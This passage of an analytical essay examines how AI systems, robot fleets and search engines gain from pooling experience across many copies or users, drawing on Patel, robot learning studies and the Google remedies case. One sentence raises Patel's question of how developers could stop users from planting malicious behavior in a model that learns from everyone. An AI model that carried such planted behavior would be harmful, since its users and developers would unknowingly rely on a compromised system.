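The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, drew a much more dramatic conclusion from non-rival lessons. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.) He argued that language models were held back mainly by the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep improving through work as employees do. Models with this ability could take jobs throughout the economy and merge what they learned, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job at once. Patel thought this AI might become superintelligent quite quickly without better algorithms, and he called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people do by 2032.

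In a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that this might happen more slowly if learning a lot from each example takes much more computing. He expected AI to make up for learning less from each example partly by learning from far more data than any person sees, since many copies can use the result.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was more cautious about the size of the gains. He describes a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge, in which agents do specialized jobs and then bring what they have learned back to a "hive mind" model, which trains on it in batches. Patel expected no runaway gains for the first company to make progress on continual learning, because others would soon work out how to copy it. He also expected diminishing returns. The first 1,000 consultant agents would each learn a great deal and the next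 1,000 less, and he wouldn't be surprised if the benefit followed a power law in the number of instances.

The optimist and the pessimist may be describing the same curve. With β = 0.28, going from one agent to 1,000 removes 86% of the reducible loss, and the next 1,000 remove another 2.5 percentage points. Patel doubts that the millionth agent would see something very important that the other 999,999 had missed. That seems right, but its experience may still be worth merging, because even a minor lesson can help a million copies.

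Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, predicted that the returns to being ahead would accelerate. The best model would attract more users with harder work, learn more from them and get further ahead. Companies would also feel pressure to release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about four months before releasing it, and under continual learning such a delay would mean giving up four months of lessons from customers. These predictions are hard to reconcile with what Patel had observed the previous December, that earlier supposed flywheels, such as user engagement with chatbots, had done very little to reduce competition.

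Patel also admits that pooling many separately updated models into one "may be technically more challenging" than updating one customer's model. Two copies that started out identical may have changed the same internal numbers in opposite directions, and a simple average could lose what both had learned. He expects developers to solve this eventually, but he doesn't say how.

Keeping the copies separate would also take more computing. Processors run a model efficiently only when they handle many requests for the same version at once. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to run efficiently, and that a single user with a personal version might need over 100 times as much computing per request. Merging the copies into one model therefore saves computing as well as spreading what each copy learns.

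Some lessons may not require changing the model. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that agents whose models stay fixed can learn from the feedback that ordinary work produces, and that the lessons one model stores also help other models. Patel thinks written notes are a poor substitute for changing the model, and compares them to teaching the saxophone by passing instructions from one beginner to the next. Both could be right, since some skills may be much harder to write down than others. *Learning on the Job* doesn't show how the benefit changes with the size of the group. *Continual-ARC* (2026) does vary the number of users who share what a system learns, but only between one, two and four.

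### Skills that may need deployment

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most skills, a developer can't avoid all this by generating practice data in a data center. AI systems get good at what they practice, and for most jobs the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of people doing the work, so learning more from each example doesn't help.

Reed argues that simulations have two problems. First, a system that doesn't yet understand a job can't reliably judge whether it is improving at it. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a software engineering test. Second, some of the necessary information doesn't exist until real customers react to the product, so even a very intelligent simulator couldn't produce it.

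Reed calls the claim about missing data partly a guess, and he makes an exception for coding, where the work itself is text. Even there, the company behind the coding tool Cursor trains its model on real user interactions. Its *Real-time RL for Composer* explains that simulating the person who directs the model is much harder than simulating a computer, and reports that the company can produce a new version of the model every five hours.

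If Reed is right, some collectives start with almost no useful outside data. Nearly everything they learn from then comes from their own instances, so doubling the number of instances nearly doubles the data. But his argument also implies that each lesson helps fewer copies. If skills come one at a time, through practice at each task, an AI negotiator's experience does little for an AI plumber. The N in βR should then count only the copies that do similar work.

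### Output per copy and total output

None of these calculations includes overhead. Take again the group in which each copy spends 1% of its time on each of the others. With γ = 0.095, output per copy peaks at about 9 copies. Total output is N times output per copy:

N·q(N) = N^1.095·(1.01 − 0.01N)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

N = 101·(1 + γ)/(2 + γ) = 52.8

so total output peaks at about 53 copies. Each of them then produces 30% less than a lone copy would, but together they produce as much as 37 lone copies, compared with about 10 for the group of nine.

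Learning raises this peak much more than it changes the group size at which the peak occurs. Without learning, total output would peak at 50 or 51 copies and equal that of about 25 copies working alone. This kind of overhead largely determines the best size, and pooled experience makes a group of roughly that size about 45% more productive.

An operator who can run extra copies for free should maximize total output and choose 53. Copies normally cost something, though, and the best size falls as they get more expensive:

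| Cost of running one copy, as a share of what a lone copy produces | Most profitable number of copies | Output per copy | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53 | 0.70 | 37.1 |
| 50% | 36 | 0.91 | 32.9 |
| 100% | 16 | 1.11 | 17.7 |
| 113% | 9 | 1.13 | 10.2 |

Output is measured in units of what a lone copy produces. If each copy costs 113% of that amount, even the most productive group barely breaks even. Output per copy is therefore a better guide than total output when copies are expensive compared with what they earn, as robots may be. When copies are cheap, total output is better.

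Output per copy is also the right measure for deciding how to divide a fixed number of copies into groups. If an operator splits 477 copies into nine groups of 53, they produce as much as 334 copies working alone, so the operator would do better not to group them. Splitting them into 53 groups of nine raises their output to that of 541 lone copies.

Even groups of nine waste most of what the copies learn, because each group learns only from its own members. If the overhead comes from working together, the operator can keep the working groups small and still train one model on every copy's records. With groups of nine and experience pooled across all 477 copies, output rises to that of 788 lone copies, before accounting for the merging. The best size for a working group can therefore be far smaller than the best number of copies to pool experience from.

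A developer and its customers can also care about different measures. A customer who rents one copy out of a million cares how well that copy works, and gets about a millionth of the benefit from the lessons that copy generates. The developer who owns the model can profit from the whole benefit, and so has a reason to pay for merging that no single customer has.

### What by-product experience has to pay for

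A taxi company puts another self-driving car on the road because the fares cover its cost, and the car makes recordings as it carries passengers. If those recordings improve the other cars, the improvement only has to be worth more than the cost of merging them, because passengers have already paid for the driving.

Ignoring overhead, a new copy's experience adds γ times the output of one copy to the collective. Merging its records is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than that, which is 9.5% of a copy's output when γ = 0.095. This percentage doesn't depend on fleet size. A car that drives only to collect data is much harder to justify, because the same 9.5% also has to cover the vehicle, the electricity and any safety driver. In 2019, Jones and Tonetti drew the same contrast between Tesla, which gathered data while its customers drove, and Waymo, which built artificial towns for test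 drives.

Part of the merging cost per copy falls as the collective grows. If a training run costs the same however many copies receive the result, ten times as many copies means a tenth of the cost for each. *What fully automated firms will look like*, which Patel developed with Erdil and Besiroglu, argues that a firm could afford to train its copies to doctoral level in every relevant field by spreading the cost over thousands of them. Patel was only 25% sure that the essay roughly described how such firms will work.

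Other merging costs rise with each additional record, but an operator doesn't have to use every record. If merging all of a copy's records would cost twice what the last of them are worth, the operator does best to merge a little under half and delete the rest. High merging costs are therefore a reason to learn from a sample, but not necessarily to stop adding copies that already pay for themselves.

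Merging can involve expenses beyond computing. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel expects AI companies to subsidize customers who let the companies train on their work. He also asks how developers would stop users from planting malicious behavior in a model that learns from everyone. With γ = 0.095, the subsidies, security checks and training could together cost no more than 9.5% of what a copy produces.

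## How much robots and vehicles gain from more shared experience

Most of the exponents so far come from text and images. Curves for physical work are rarer because each one requires running and scoring hundreds of real trials. Researchers also tend to plot a robot's failures instead of a model's loss. The published curves are mostly steeper than those for language. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites a meta-analysis of 327 papers that found the same thing.

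### New places and repeated practice

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied robots that learn a task by copying human demonstrations. People with hand-held grippers recorded over 40,000 demonstrations, mostly of pouring water from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad. For each of these two tasks, the team recorded about 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in a single place, then with one object in each of 32 places, and then with a different object in each of 32 places.

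The researchers trained policies, the programs that turn camera images into movements, on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these settings. They tested each policy on objects or places that were not in its training data. Testers marked every step of the task, and the marks add up to a score between 0 and 1. The project took more than 15,000 robot trials.

The gap between the robot's score and a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of settings:

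| What grew from 1 to 32 | Pouring water: exponent | Cut in gap per doubling | Placing a mouse: exponent | Cut in gap per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, in one place | 0.70 | 39% | 0.70 | 38% |
| Places, with one object | 0.84 | 44% | 0.47 | 28% |
| Places, each with its own object | 0.58 | 33% | 0.68 | 38% |

These robots could halve their gap with roughly three times as many places, whereas a language model with β = 0.28 needs about 12 times as much data to halve its reducible loss.

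That comparison makes the robots look slightly better than it should. Each curve has only six points, starts from a single setting and covers five doublings, so it describes the early part of learning one narrow task. The fits also assume no lower limit on error. Lin and colleagues extrapolate the last curve for the mouse task to predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, 37 times as many as they had, but they left testing this to others.

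The fast gains also depended on the policy's vision component having already learned from a large collection of images. When the team replaced it with one trained from scratch, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

Repeating a task in the same places helped much less. The score stopped rising after about 50 demonstrations per place, or about 400 in total with 8 places, 800 with 16, and 1,600 with 32. The team had about 3,600 usable demonstrations of each task from the 32 places, so more than half added almost nothing.

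Adding new objects in known places raised the robot's pouring score when it had trained in only one place, from 0.14 with one bottle to 0.36 with four. When it had trained in 16 places, going from one bottle per place to four left the score at about 0.73.

### One more robot, in a familiar or an unfamiliar site

Suppose a collective already works at 32 sites and learns at the mouse-task rate of β = 0.68. A robot at a 33rd site would cut the gap at every future site by about 2%, once it had recorded some 50 good examples. A second robot at one of the existing 32 sites would do almost nothing to reduce that gap, because the first has already recorded enough there. The N in the scaling law should therefore count sites instead of robots when it is used to estimate gains at future sites.

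The newcomer benefits from the group immediately. Policies trained on 50 demonstrations from each of 32 places succeeded in 85% of pouring trials and 92.5% of mouse trials in places outside the training data. The same method had success rates of 87.5% for folding towels and 90% for unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data for those two tasks in one afternoon.

Lin and colleagues tested their policies only on new objects or in new places, so they didn't measure whether a hundredth demonstration in a stockroom helps a robot that will keep working in that stockroom. It may well help, especially if the job is difficult, and the fleet experiments below are some evidence that it does.

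Variety in the robots' bodies can matter too. *Physical AI* describes a study by Ai and colleagues that trained walking controllers on about 1,000 computer-generated bodies. Adding new bodies improved walking on unseen bodies substantially more than adding data from bodies already in the training set. A company with identical robots doesn't get this benefit, but it also needs it less, since its next robot will have the same body.

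### Recorded hours and effective data

A robot's recordings are nested, with many frames in each attempt, many attempts at each task, and many tasks at each site. Two attempts on the same shelf under the same lights have a lot in common. *Physical AI* warns that measuring a dataset in hours treats such recordings as independent, and that much of a robot dataset behaves like repeated data.

A simple formula from statistics shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each of S sites records h hours, and that any two hours from the same site have a correlation of ρ. If each hour gives a noisy estimate of something with variance σ², the average over one site has variance

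σ²·[1 + (h − 1)ρ] / h

With independent hours it would be σ²/h. The effective number of hours from all the sites is therefore

S·h / [1 + (h − 1)ρ]

As h grows, each site's contribution approaches 1/ρ independent hours. Even a correlation of ρ = 0.1 limits a site to the value of 10 independent hours, however long the robot works there.

| Collective | Recorded hours | Effective hours at ρ = 0.1 |
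|---|---|---|
| 100 sites, 100 hours each | 10,000 | 917 |
| 100 sites, 200 hours each | 20,000 | 957 |
| 200 sites, 100 hours each | 20,000 | 1,835 |

Both larger collectives doubled their recordings, one by doubling the number of sites and the other by doubling the hours at the old sites. If error follows effective hours with β = 0.28, adding sites cuts the reducible loss by 17.6%, while adding hours at the old sites cuts it by 1.2%. An operator who saw only the second result and plotted it against recorded hours would estimate β at 0.017 and might wrongly conclude that the robots had almost stopped learning.

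A policy learns much more than one average, so the formula is only a rough guide, and ρ will differ between skills. How to grip a standard box hardly depends on the building, so hours from one site may teach that skill nearly as well as hours from many. Aisle layouts vary between buildings, so learning to navigate them may benefit more from experience at many sites.

Nie, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Teach and Grow*, build the same distinction into a proposed scaling law for robots that store skills explicitly. They give each past experience a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how reliable it is, how much it adds and whether the robot can find and reuse it. They call the sum of these weights "effective reusable experience" and predict that as it grows, errors on related future tasks fall according to a power law, down to a floor. This is a hypothesis, and they describe the experiment that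 would test it.

Choosing records carefully can recover some of the loss. *Physical AI* describes a method called CUPID, which estimates how each demonstration affects a robot's performance. On a simulated benchmark, policies trained on the best third or less of the data matched the state of the art.

### The largest datasets

Companies now train robots on far more data than Lin and colleagues had, but they mostly vary the number of hours of data, and their curves mostly show prediction error.

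Generalist AI, a robotics company, trained its GEN-0 models on over 270,000 hours of real manipulation data. The survey *Physical AI* reports that the models' error in predicting the next movements, measured after further training on particular tasks, fell as a power law in the amount of pretraining data, but it does not give the exponent. It also reports that models with about a billion parameters stopped improving as data grew, while those with seven billion or more kept improving. If the same holds for fleets, the operator of a large fleet may have to put a bigger and slower model in every robot to benefit from the extra records.

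Prediction error can also be a misleading measure of how well a robot will perform. *Physical AI* cites an older study in which the version of a policy with the lowest error on held-out data did significantly worse on the robot than the version with the highest success rate.

NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) compares prediction error with robot performance as training video increases. The researchers trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video of people working with their hands. The full collection covers 9,869 scenes and 6,015 tasks. After further training, a robot with a many-jointed hand attempted five delicate tasks, such as rolling up a shirt. Its average score rose with each increase in video, and the prediction error fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the hours (R² = 0.9983).

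That line is different from a power law:

L(D) = a − b·ln D

Each doubling of the video lowers the loss by the same amount, b·ln 2, rather than by the same fraction. This can't continue forever, because the loss would eventually go below zero. But 1,000 to 20,000 hours is only 4.3 doublings, and over such a short range a power law with a small exponent looks almost the same. The excellent fit is good evidence that more video still helped at 20,000 hours, but it doesn't show how much even a tenth doubling would help.

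The video came from people, so this curve shows how much outside experience a new collective could start with rather than what another robot contributes. If every hour were worth the same, a robot's eight-hour shift would add 0.04% to NVIDIA's collection, which would be too little to justify merging it.

Cars record data as they drive, so their data is much cheaper to collect than robot data. In 2025, Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo trained models on 500,000 hours of driving to predict how other road users would move and to plan a route among them. According to *Physical AI*, the loss fell as a power law in training compute, and driving also improved in tests where the model's own decisions changed what happened next.

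Because compute combines model size and data, the result doesn't show how much performance improves when the fleet doubles. But the Waymo team also measured how model size and data should grow together, and found that the best model size grows 1.5 times as fast as the dataset. In a power law, this means doubling the data calls for a model 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as large. If training compute is proportional to model size times data, it rises about 5.7-fold. To get the full benefit of doubling its fleet, a carmaker would then have to spend much more on training and run a larger model in each car. A better average score may also be a poor guide to the rare failures that matter most on the road.

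### Sixteen robots with one policy

AGIBOT's *Learning while Deploying* (2026) is the experiment that most resembles a learning collective. The Chinese robot maker ran the same policy on 16 two-armed robots across eight tasks. Each robot uploaded its attempts, including failures and moments when a person took over. A central computer trained the policy on all the robots' attempts together and regularly sent the updated version back to them.

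Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that 16 robots collected about 60 hours of experience in total during a four-hour session. Four robots restocked groceries in four different situations. The other 12 worked in groups of three on jobs that took several minutes each: brewing tea, making juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes. The average score across the eight tasks rose from 88% to 95%.

This 95% is a success rate only for the grocery tasks, though it is often described as one for all the tasks. On the longer jobs, evaluators scored each step, giving half marks for small flaws or a single retry, and the average score was 91%. If a job has six steps and the robot has an independent 91% chance of getting each one right, it completes the whole job without a flaw only 57% of the time.

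The improvement is still surprisingly large. Before the session, the policy had trained on 652.5 hours of demonstrations, earlier attempts and deliberate exploration of mistakes. The session added about 9% to that and removed 58% of the remaining shortfall. A power law fitted to those two points would have an implausibly high exponent of about 10. An hour of the robots' own recent work evidently helped far more than an average hour of the earlier data. The training method also drew about half of each batch from the new recordings, which gave them much more weight than their share of the data.

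*SOP* (2026), an earlier AgiBot project, has a cleaner comparison. A policy trained on about 80 hours of demonstrations succeeded 57.6% of the time. Doubling the demonstrations to about 160 hours raised this to 61.2%, cutting failures by 8.5%. Three hours of practice with human corrections instead raised success from 57.1% to 80.0%, cutting failures by more than half.

Practice probably had an advantage because it showed the policy's current mistakes, which a demonstrator can't anticipate. A robot's shift is therefore still useful alongside NVIDIA's 20,000 hours of video, because it records errors the robot still makes after training on the video. The advantage should shrink as the policy improves and the robot records fewer useful failures.

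How robots learn from pooled experience also matters. Wang and colleagues gave two other training methods at least as many hours of fresh robot experience as the new one, and both averaged 85%. They fell 15 percentage points short of 100%, three times the new method's shortfall.

Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that 16 robots can improve one policy together. They didn't vary the number of robots, so the experiment doesn't show whether 32 would have improved the policy more or whether eight would have done just as well.

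### Changing the number of robots

At least two studies varied the number of robots. In *SOP*, one, two or four robots restocked groceries for three hours, and people stepped in when a robot was about to fail.

| Robots | Success after 3 hours | Minutes to reach 80% success | Total robot-minutes to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 174 | 174 |
| 2 | 88.7% | 127 | 253 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 72 | 287 |

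The first doubling cut failures by 42% and the second by 34%, both similar to the gains Lin and colleagues found from doubling the number of places.

Four robots reached 80% success 2.4 times as fast as one, so together they used 65% more robot time. *SOP* describes this speedup as approximately linear, though a linear speedup would be fourfold. One possible reason for the shortfall is that four robots spend much of their first hour making the same early mistakes, while a lone robot has an improved policy by its third hour. A fixed training speed at the central computer would also limit the speedup. Four robots suit an operator who needs results quickly, but one who pays by the robot-hour may prefer to use a single robot and wait longer.

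*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) covers experiments with up to 96 robots. The robots started with a policy trained on human demonstrations and corrections, then learned only from their own attempts. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. When a robot failed, the system looked up similar moments in other robots' successful attempts and trained more heavily on those.

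Each run lasted seven to eight hours, however many robots took part. The researchers then tested the policy in 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no data. The hardest job was packing a phone, its case, a manual, a charger and a cable into a box and closing the lid, which took two to three minutes:

| Robots | Failures in 120 trials | Success rate | Cut in failures from the row above | Rise in successes from the row above |
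|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59 | 50.8% | | |
| 8 | 35 | 70.8% | 41% | 39% |
| 16 | 16 | 86.7% | 54% | 22% |
| 32 | 9 | 92.5% | 44% | 7% |
| 64 | 6 | 95.0% | 33% | 3% |
| 96 | 2 | 98.3% | 67% | 4% |

A power law fitted to all six rows has an exponent of 0.99, so each doubling halves the failures. Without the last row, the exponent is 0.86 and each doubling cuts failures by 45%. Both declines are far steeper than any measured for language models.

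Several problems make these exponents hard to interpret. The last row is based on two failures, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 5.9% for the failure rate. The starting policy succeeded 79.2% of the time, so learning from four or eight robots made it worse. The researchers suggest that small fleets don't collect enough successful attempts to cover the different ways of failing. Part of the steep early improvement therefore comes from larger fleets harming the policy less. Larger fleets also used more computing power, with one training process for every four robots.

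The other four tasks used smaller fleets and gave uneven results. Doubling from 8 robots to 16 cut T-shirt folding failures from seven to two, but doubling from 16 to 32 cut stool assembly failures only from nine to eight. Across the last full doubling in each of the five tasks, failures fell by 38%, from 32 to 20 in 600 trials. This is probably the most reliable single figure from the study.

These results seem to contradict Lin and colleagues, who found that repeating a task in the same setting soon stopped helping. The results may differ because Lin and colleagues tested their policies on unfamiliar objects or in unfamiliar places, while the 96-robot study tested the same job on robots of the same model. The phone packing was also much harder than moving a mouse, with more ways to go wrong. More practice seems to keep helping for longer when the robot will do the job it practiced.

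The learning method again mattered about as much as the number of robots. Without the search for similar successful moments, 16 robots reached only 64.2% success, which was lower than eight robots achieved with it.

Human supervision didn't scale nearly as well. In the earlier stage, when people corrected the robots as they worked, going from 8 robots to 16 raised phone-packing success from 65.0% to only 67.5%. On the stool task, it lowered success from 80.0% to 63.3%. The researchers think people may not have been able to watch and correct so many robots. If so, the extra robots added experience, but too little of it came with good corrections.

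### More robots or more hours

Both studies gave each robot a fixed amount of time, so doubling the robots also doubled the total hours. Neither design shows how much of the gain came from having different robots and how much from having more recordings. If only the hours matter, an operator could run 16 robots for six days instead of buying 96 and running them for one.

The 96-robot study hints that training on different robots helps. Training a phone-charging policy on human corrections from a single robot cut its success rate on the two test robots from 15.8% to 0.8%. Training with four robots raised it to 59.2%. The researchers think the single-robot policy had adapted to that robot's surroundings and its operator's habits. More hours on that robot might have made this worse, but they didn't test it.

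The phone-packing table also shows that even when learning reduces failures steeply, the gain in output can quickly become too small to offset the coordination overhead. Going from 8 robots to 16 raised successes per attempt by 22%, so a robot could lose up to 18% of its productive time to overhead before the doubling lowered its output. Going from 32 to 64 cut failures by a third but raised successes by only 2.7%, a gain that losing 2.6% of productive time would cancel.

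An operator doesn't need every robot to take part in the learning, though. The final policy worked on two robots that had not contributed to its training, so a company with 10,000 robots packing phones in similar stations could let 96 of them learn for a day and copy the policy to the rest.

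## How much search engines, forecasting systems and assistants gain from more users

The largest robot experiment pooled the work of 96 machines, while Google pools the records of billions of searches a day. Each record shows what somebody typed and which link they clicked, and the engine uses it to rank links for the next person who types something similar. A user's session here corresponds to an instance. Regulators have considered making Google share these records with its rivals, so economists have tried to measure the records' value.

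### What Google's data would do for Bing

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Microsoft's internal logs to follow 43,991 search terms for a year, starting with terms that nobody had typed into Bing during the previous year. They measured quality by the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicks the top link.

Many common search terms, such as "facebook.com", are easy to answer, so comparing them with rare terms would mislead. Following each term over time avoids that problem, but people who look up a news event on the first day may click more than people who only want to check its date a week later. The team therefore counted only the changes in click-through that came from Bing putting a different link on top.

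After n searches for a term, they estimate, its click-through rate has risen by

b·(n^(1−s) − 1)/(1 − s)

with b = 0.0056 and s = 0.946. If s were exactly 1, this would become b·ln n, and every doubling of searches would add the same amount. The estimate is close to that. A doubling adds 0.4 percentage points for a brand-new term and about 0.65 for one with 10,000 searches behind it. The size of the effect is in line with older work. Going from one search to 5,000 adds 6.1 points by this formula, compared with 3 to 5 points in Schaefer and Sapi's 2023 study of Yahoo.

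If Bing had Google's data as well as its own, its overall click-through rate on the top link would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, an increase of 5.5%. Google has about 89% of the two engines' desktop market, so Bing would be learning from roughly nine times as much data, and each doubling would add about 0.4 percentage points. If clicks on the top link measure useful output, γ is only about 0.025, and doubling the number of users raises output per search by 1.7%. Clicks are a crude measure, though, because a user may find the answer in the second link or without clicking at all.

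Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative. It relies on new search terms, which rarely become very popular, and it assumes that extra data helps only by changing which links Bing shows and in what order. A version that lets Bing learn about one term from searches for others gave similar results.

They also simulated how the better results would affect Bing's popularity, and Google's market share stayed at 88.9%. People don't seem to react much to moderate changes in quality. In a field experiment, the team paid Google users to try Bing and secretly reversed the order of the ordinary links for some of them. Those users rated Bing's results as worse, but the estimated drop in Bing's share was only 3.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

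### Why common queries stop improving before rare ones

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, ran a cleaner test on a much smaller engine. In April 2020 the German company Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for the same 5,000 queries using 12 different amounts of past click data, from 0.1% to 100% of what it had. Human raters then scored the results from five of these amounts for about 500 of the queries, without knowing how much data was behind each result.

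| Queries, from most to least popular | Average searches per week | Share of traffic | Effect of more data on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | levels off at about 20% of the data |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | levels off at about 20% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | levels off at about 20% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | still rising at 100% |
| Remaining 75% | 1.0 | 56% | still rising at 100% |

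The raters found Cliqz about as good as Google on popular queries but much worse on rare ones, which made up 74% of the traffic.

Results for a common query stop improving because the engine only has to choose among a limited number of plausible links. If 700 of the last 1,000 people clicked one link and 200 clicked another, the next 1,000 are very unlikely to reverse the order. When each link has only one click, one more search may determine which ranks first.

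A rare query may have no history at all. If people search independently and an engine of a given size expects to have seen some query m times, the chance that it has seen it at least once is 1 − e^(−m). Doubling the number of users doubles m:

| Expected past searches for the query | Chance of at least one | Chance after doubling the users |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 63% | 86% |
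| 0.1 | 10% | 18% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 2% |

Doubling the number of users helps a search engine most with queries it was about to receive for the first time. It does nothing for common queries and very little for extremely rare ones, which benefit from later doublings. As the user base grows, the gains shift to rarer queries, so an engine can keep improving long after it answers all the common ones well.

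The share of searches that count as rare also depends on the number of users and the period measured. At Bing, 38.7% of searches over a year were for queries typed fewer than 100 times. Cliqz's data covered fewer people and only one week, so more of their queries looked rare.

The Cliqz results probably exaggerate how much rare queries need the last part of the data. To simulate having half as much data, Cliqz halved the number of clicks recorded for each link and rounded down. This erased every link's click if it had only one, whereas a real dataset half the size would keep about half of those clicks. Klein and colleagues say the results might instead understate the need for data, because Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller dataset and because cutting clicks proportionally left out the extra noise that small samples have.

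The two studies' results for common queries may be consistent, even though the Bing formula never levels off. By that formula, going from 20% of the data to 100% adds only 1 to 1.5 points of click-through, which a handful of people scoring results on a seven-point scale could easily miss.

The studies also disagree less than they seem to about the value of sharing data, because smaller engines have more to gain. Bing already has about an eighth of Google's desktop searches, so Google's data would give it about three doublings of its own. An engine with a thousandth of Google's searches would get about ten. But Klein and colleagues think access to data is probably not enough for a small engine to compete. Their experiment couldn't show whether Cliqz would ever have matched Google on rare queries, and Cliqz announced its closure shortly after the experiment.

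Klein and colleagues describe a Chinese experiment in which Lei, Chen and Sen cut a smaller search engine off from the data of its partner, the market leader. Clicks on the smaller engine's search suggestions fell by 4.6% when its algorithm could adjust to the loss.

### What the Google case added

*United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), which set the remedies for Google's illegal search monopoly, shows how much more search data Google has than its rivals. People enter nine times as many queries on Google as on all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. One of Google's main ranking systems uses 13 months of clicks, which Bing would need more than 17 years to collect. Of 3.7 million different phrases typed into Google or Bing during one week, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

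The court accepted that returns to user data diminish, but found that the point where this happens was "far from established" and that data keeps some value beyond it. It ordered Google to share some of its click data with qualified competitors, mainly to take away an advantage Google gained through its illegal contracts. The court saw better answers to rare queries as one clear benefit of sharing. Witnesses from Microsoft and DuckDuckGo had described such queries as a particular weakness. They had an obvious interest in getting the data, but the Cliqz experiment supports their testimony.

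The court conceded in a footnote, citing Allcott and colleagues, that Bing might gain little from Google's data on desktop. It suggested that the gain could be larger on mobile, where Bing has 1.3% of queries and Google has 94.9%. That gap is about six doublings, compared with three on desktop. At 0.4 points per doubling, Google's data would raise Bing's mobile click-through rate by about 2.5 points, or less if Bing already applies what it learns on desktop to mobile.

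Some new data stays valuable even to a huge search engine because some queries depend on the user's location and others change meaning over time. "Best restaurants near me" has a different answer in every town, so the evidence has to come from each town's users. Somebody who searches for "us open" probably wants golf in June and tennis in September. When a phrase takes on a new meaning this morning, last month's searches can't show it, but an engine with more users will detect the change sooner.

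The most useful records are the hardest to share. A query about a rare disease from a small town can identify the person who typed it, even without a name attached. One common safeguard, k-anonymity, releases a record only if at least k people produced the same one, which removes the rare queries that a small engine lacks. When Google shared search data under a European law, its privacy filters excluded 99% of queries. A company that pools its own customers' records faces a version of this problem, which is a drawback of merging them.

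A better method can also improve results more than adding many users. According to testimony that the court accepted, Google's RankEmbed model gives better results than earlier ranking models, although Google trained it on a hundredth of the data. Collecting a hundred times as much data by adding users would take more than six doublings. RankEmbed was especially helpful with rare queries because it can match an unfamiliar phrase to pages that express the same meaning in different words.

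### Longer histories or more products

Search data gets bigger in several ways at once: more people search, for more things, over more years. Amazon's demand forecasts allow a partial separation. In an older study, Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, examined how forecast errors changed with the number of products, N, and with the number of periods for which each product had been on sale, T. Statistical theory suggested that errors should shrink in line with

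1/√N + 1/√T

Longer histories did improve the forecasts. Adding products made essentially no difference.

Even according to the theory, adding products helps little once there are many of them, because the sales of other products can't make up for a short record of the product in question. Suppose the two terms have equal weight and a retailer has 10,000 products with 100 weeks of sales each. The sum is then 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11. Quadrupling the number of products would lower it by less than 5%, while quadrupling the number of weeks would lower it by 45%.

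Doubling the number of copies gives a collective more parallel experience, but it doesn't provide a record of last winter. Anything that depends on seasons, wear or slow changes in taste takes time to learn, however many copies are watching.

The result may not extend to every kind of growth, however. Bajari and colleagues' comparison covers adding products, so it doesn't measure the benefit of adding customers. If twice as many people bought the same products, each week's sales would be a less noisy guide to demand. The forecasts also seem to be mostly for products with their own sales history. Other products' records might well be more useful for an item that went on sale yesterday.

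Bhutani, Ordonez and Veldkamp (2025) later looked at whole firms in *The Missing Value of Data*, inferring how much data each firm has from how accurately it forecasts its own revenue. They estimate that data is worth about 4% of US GDP, rising to about 6% in the last decade. They also argue that diminishing returns help medium-sized firms catch up, since the tenth data point improves a forecast far more than the millionth.

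In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, large stocks of data also go stale faster. A firm with a stock of knowledge Ω keeps Ω/(ρ² + vΩ) after a period without new data. If ρ² = 0.8 and v = 0.1, a firm with a stock of 10 keeps 5.6 and a firm with 100 keeps 9.3, so a tenfold lead shrinks to less than twofold. Although longer histories helped Amazon, a large firm therefore needs a steady supply of new records just to preserve its advantage, and part of what it learns from its latest users only replaces what it learned from earlier ones.

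Bhutani and colleagues don't revisit the comparison between products and periods. More generally, *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) still lists data's contribution to production as an open problem, partly because AI researchers report gains in accuracy or perplexity and economists need them measured in money.

### Assistants that train on live use

The coding tool Cursor is one of the clearest public cases of an assistant that learns from its users as they work. All the results below come from the company itself.

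Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and describes training the model by reinforcement learning on which suggestions people accept and reject. According to ZenML's summary of the project, releasing a version and collecting fresh data on it takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

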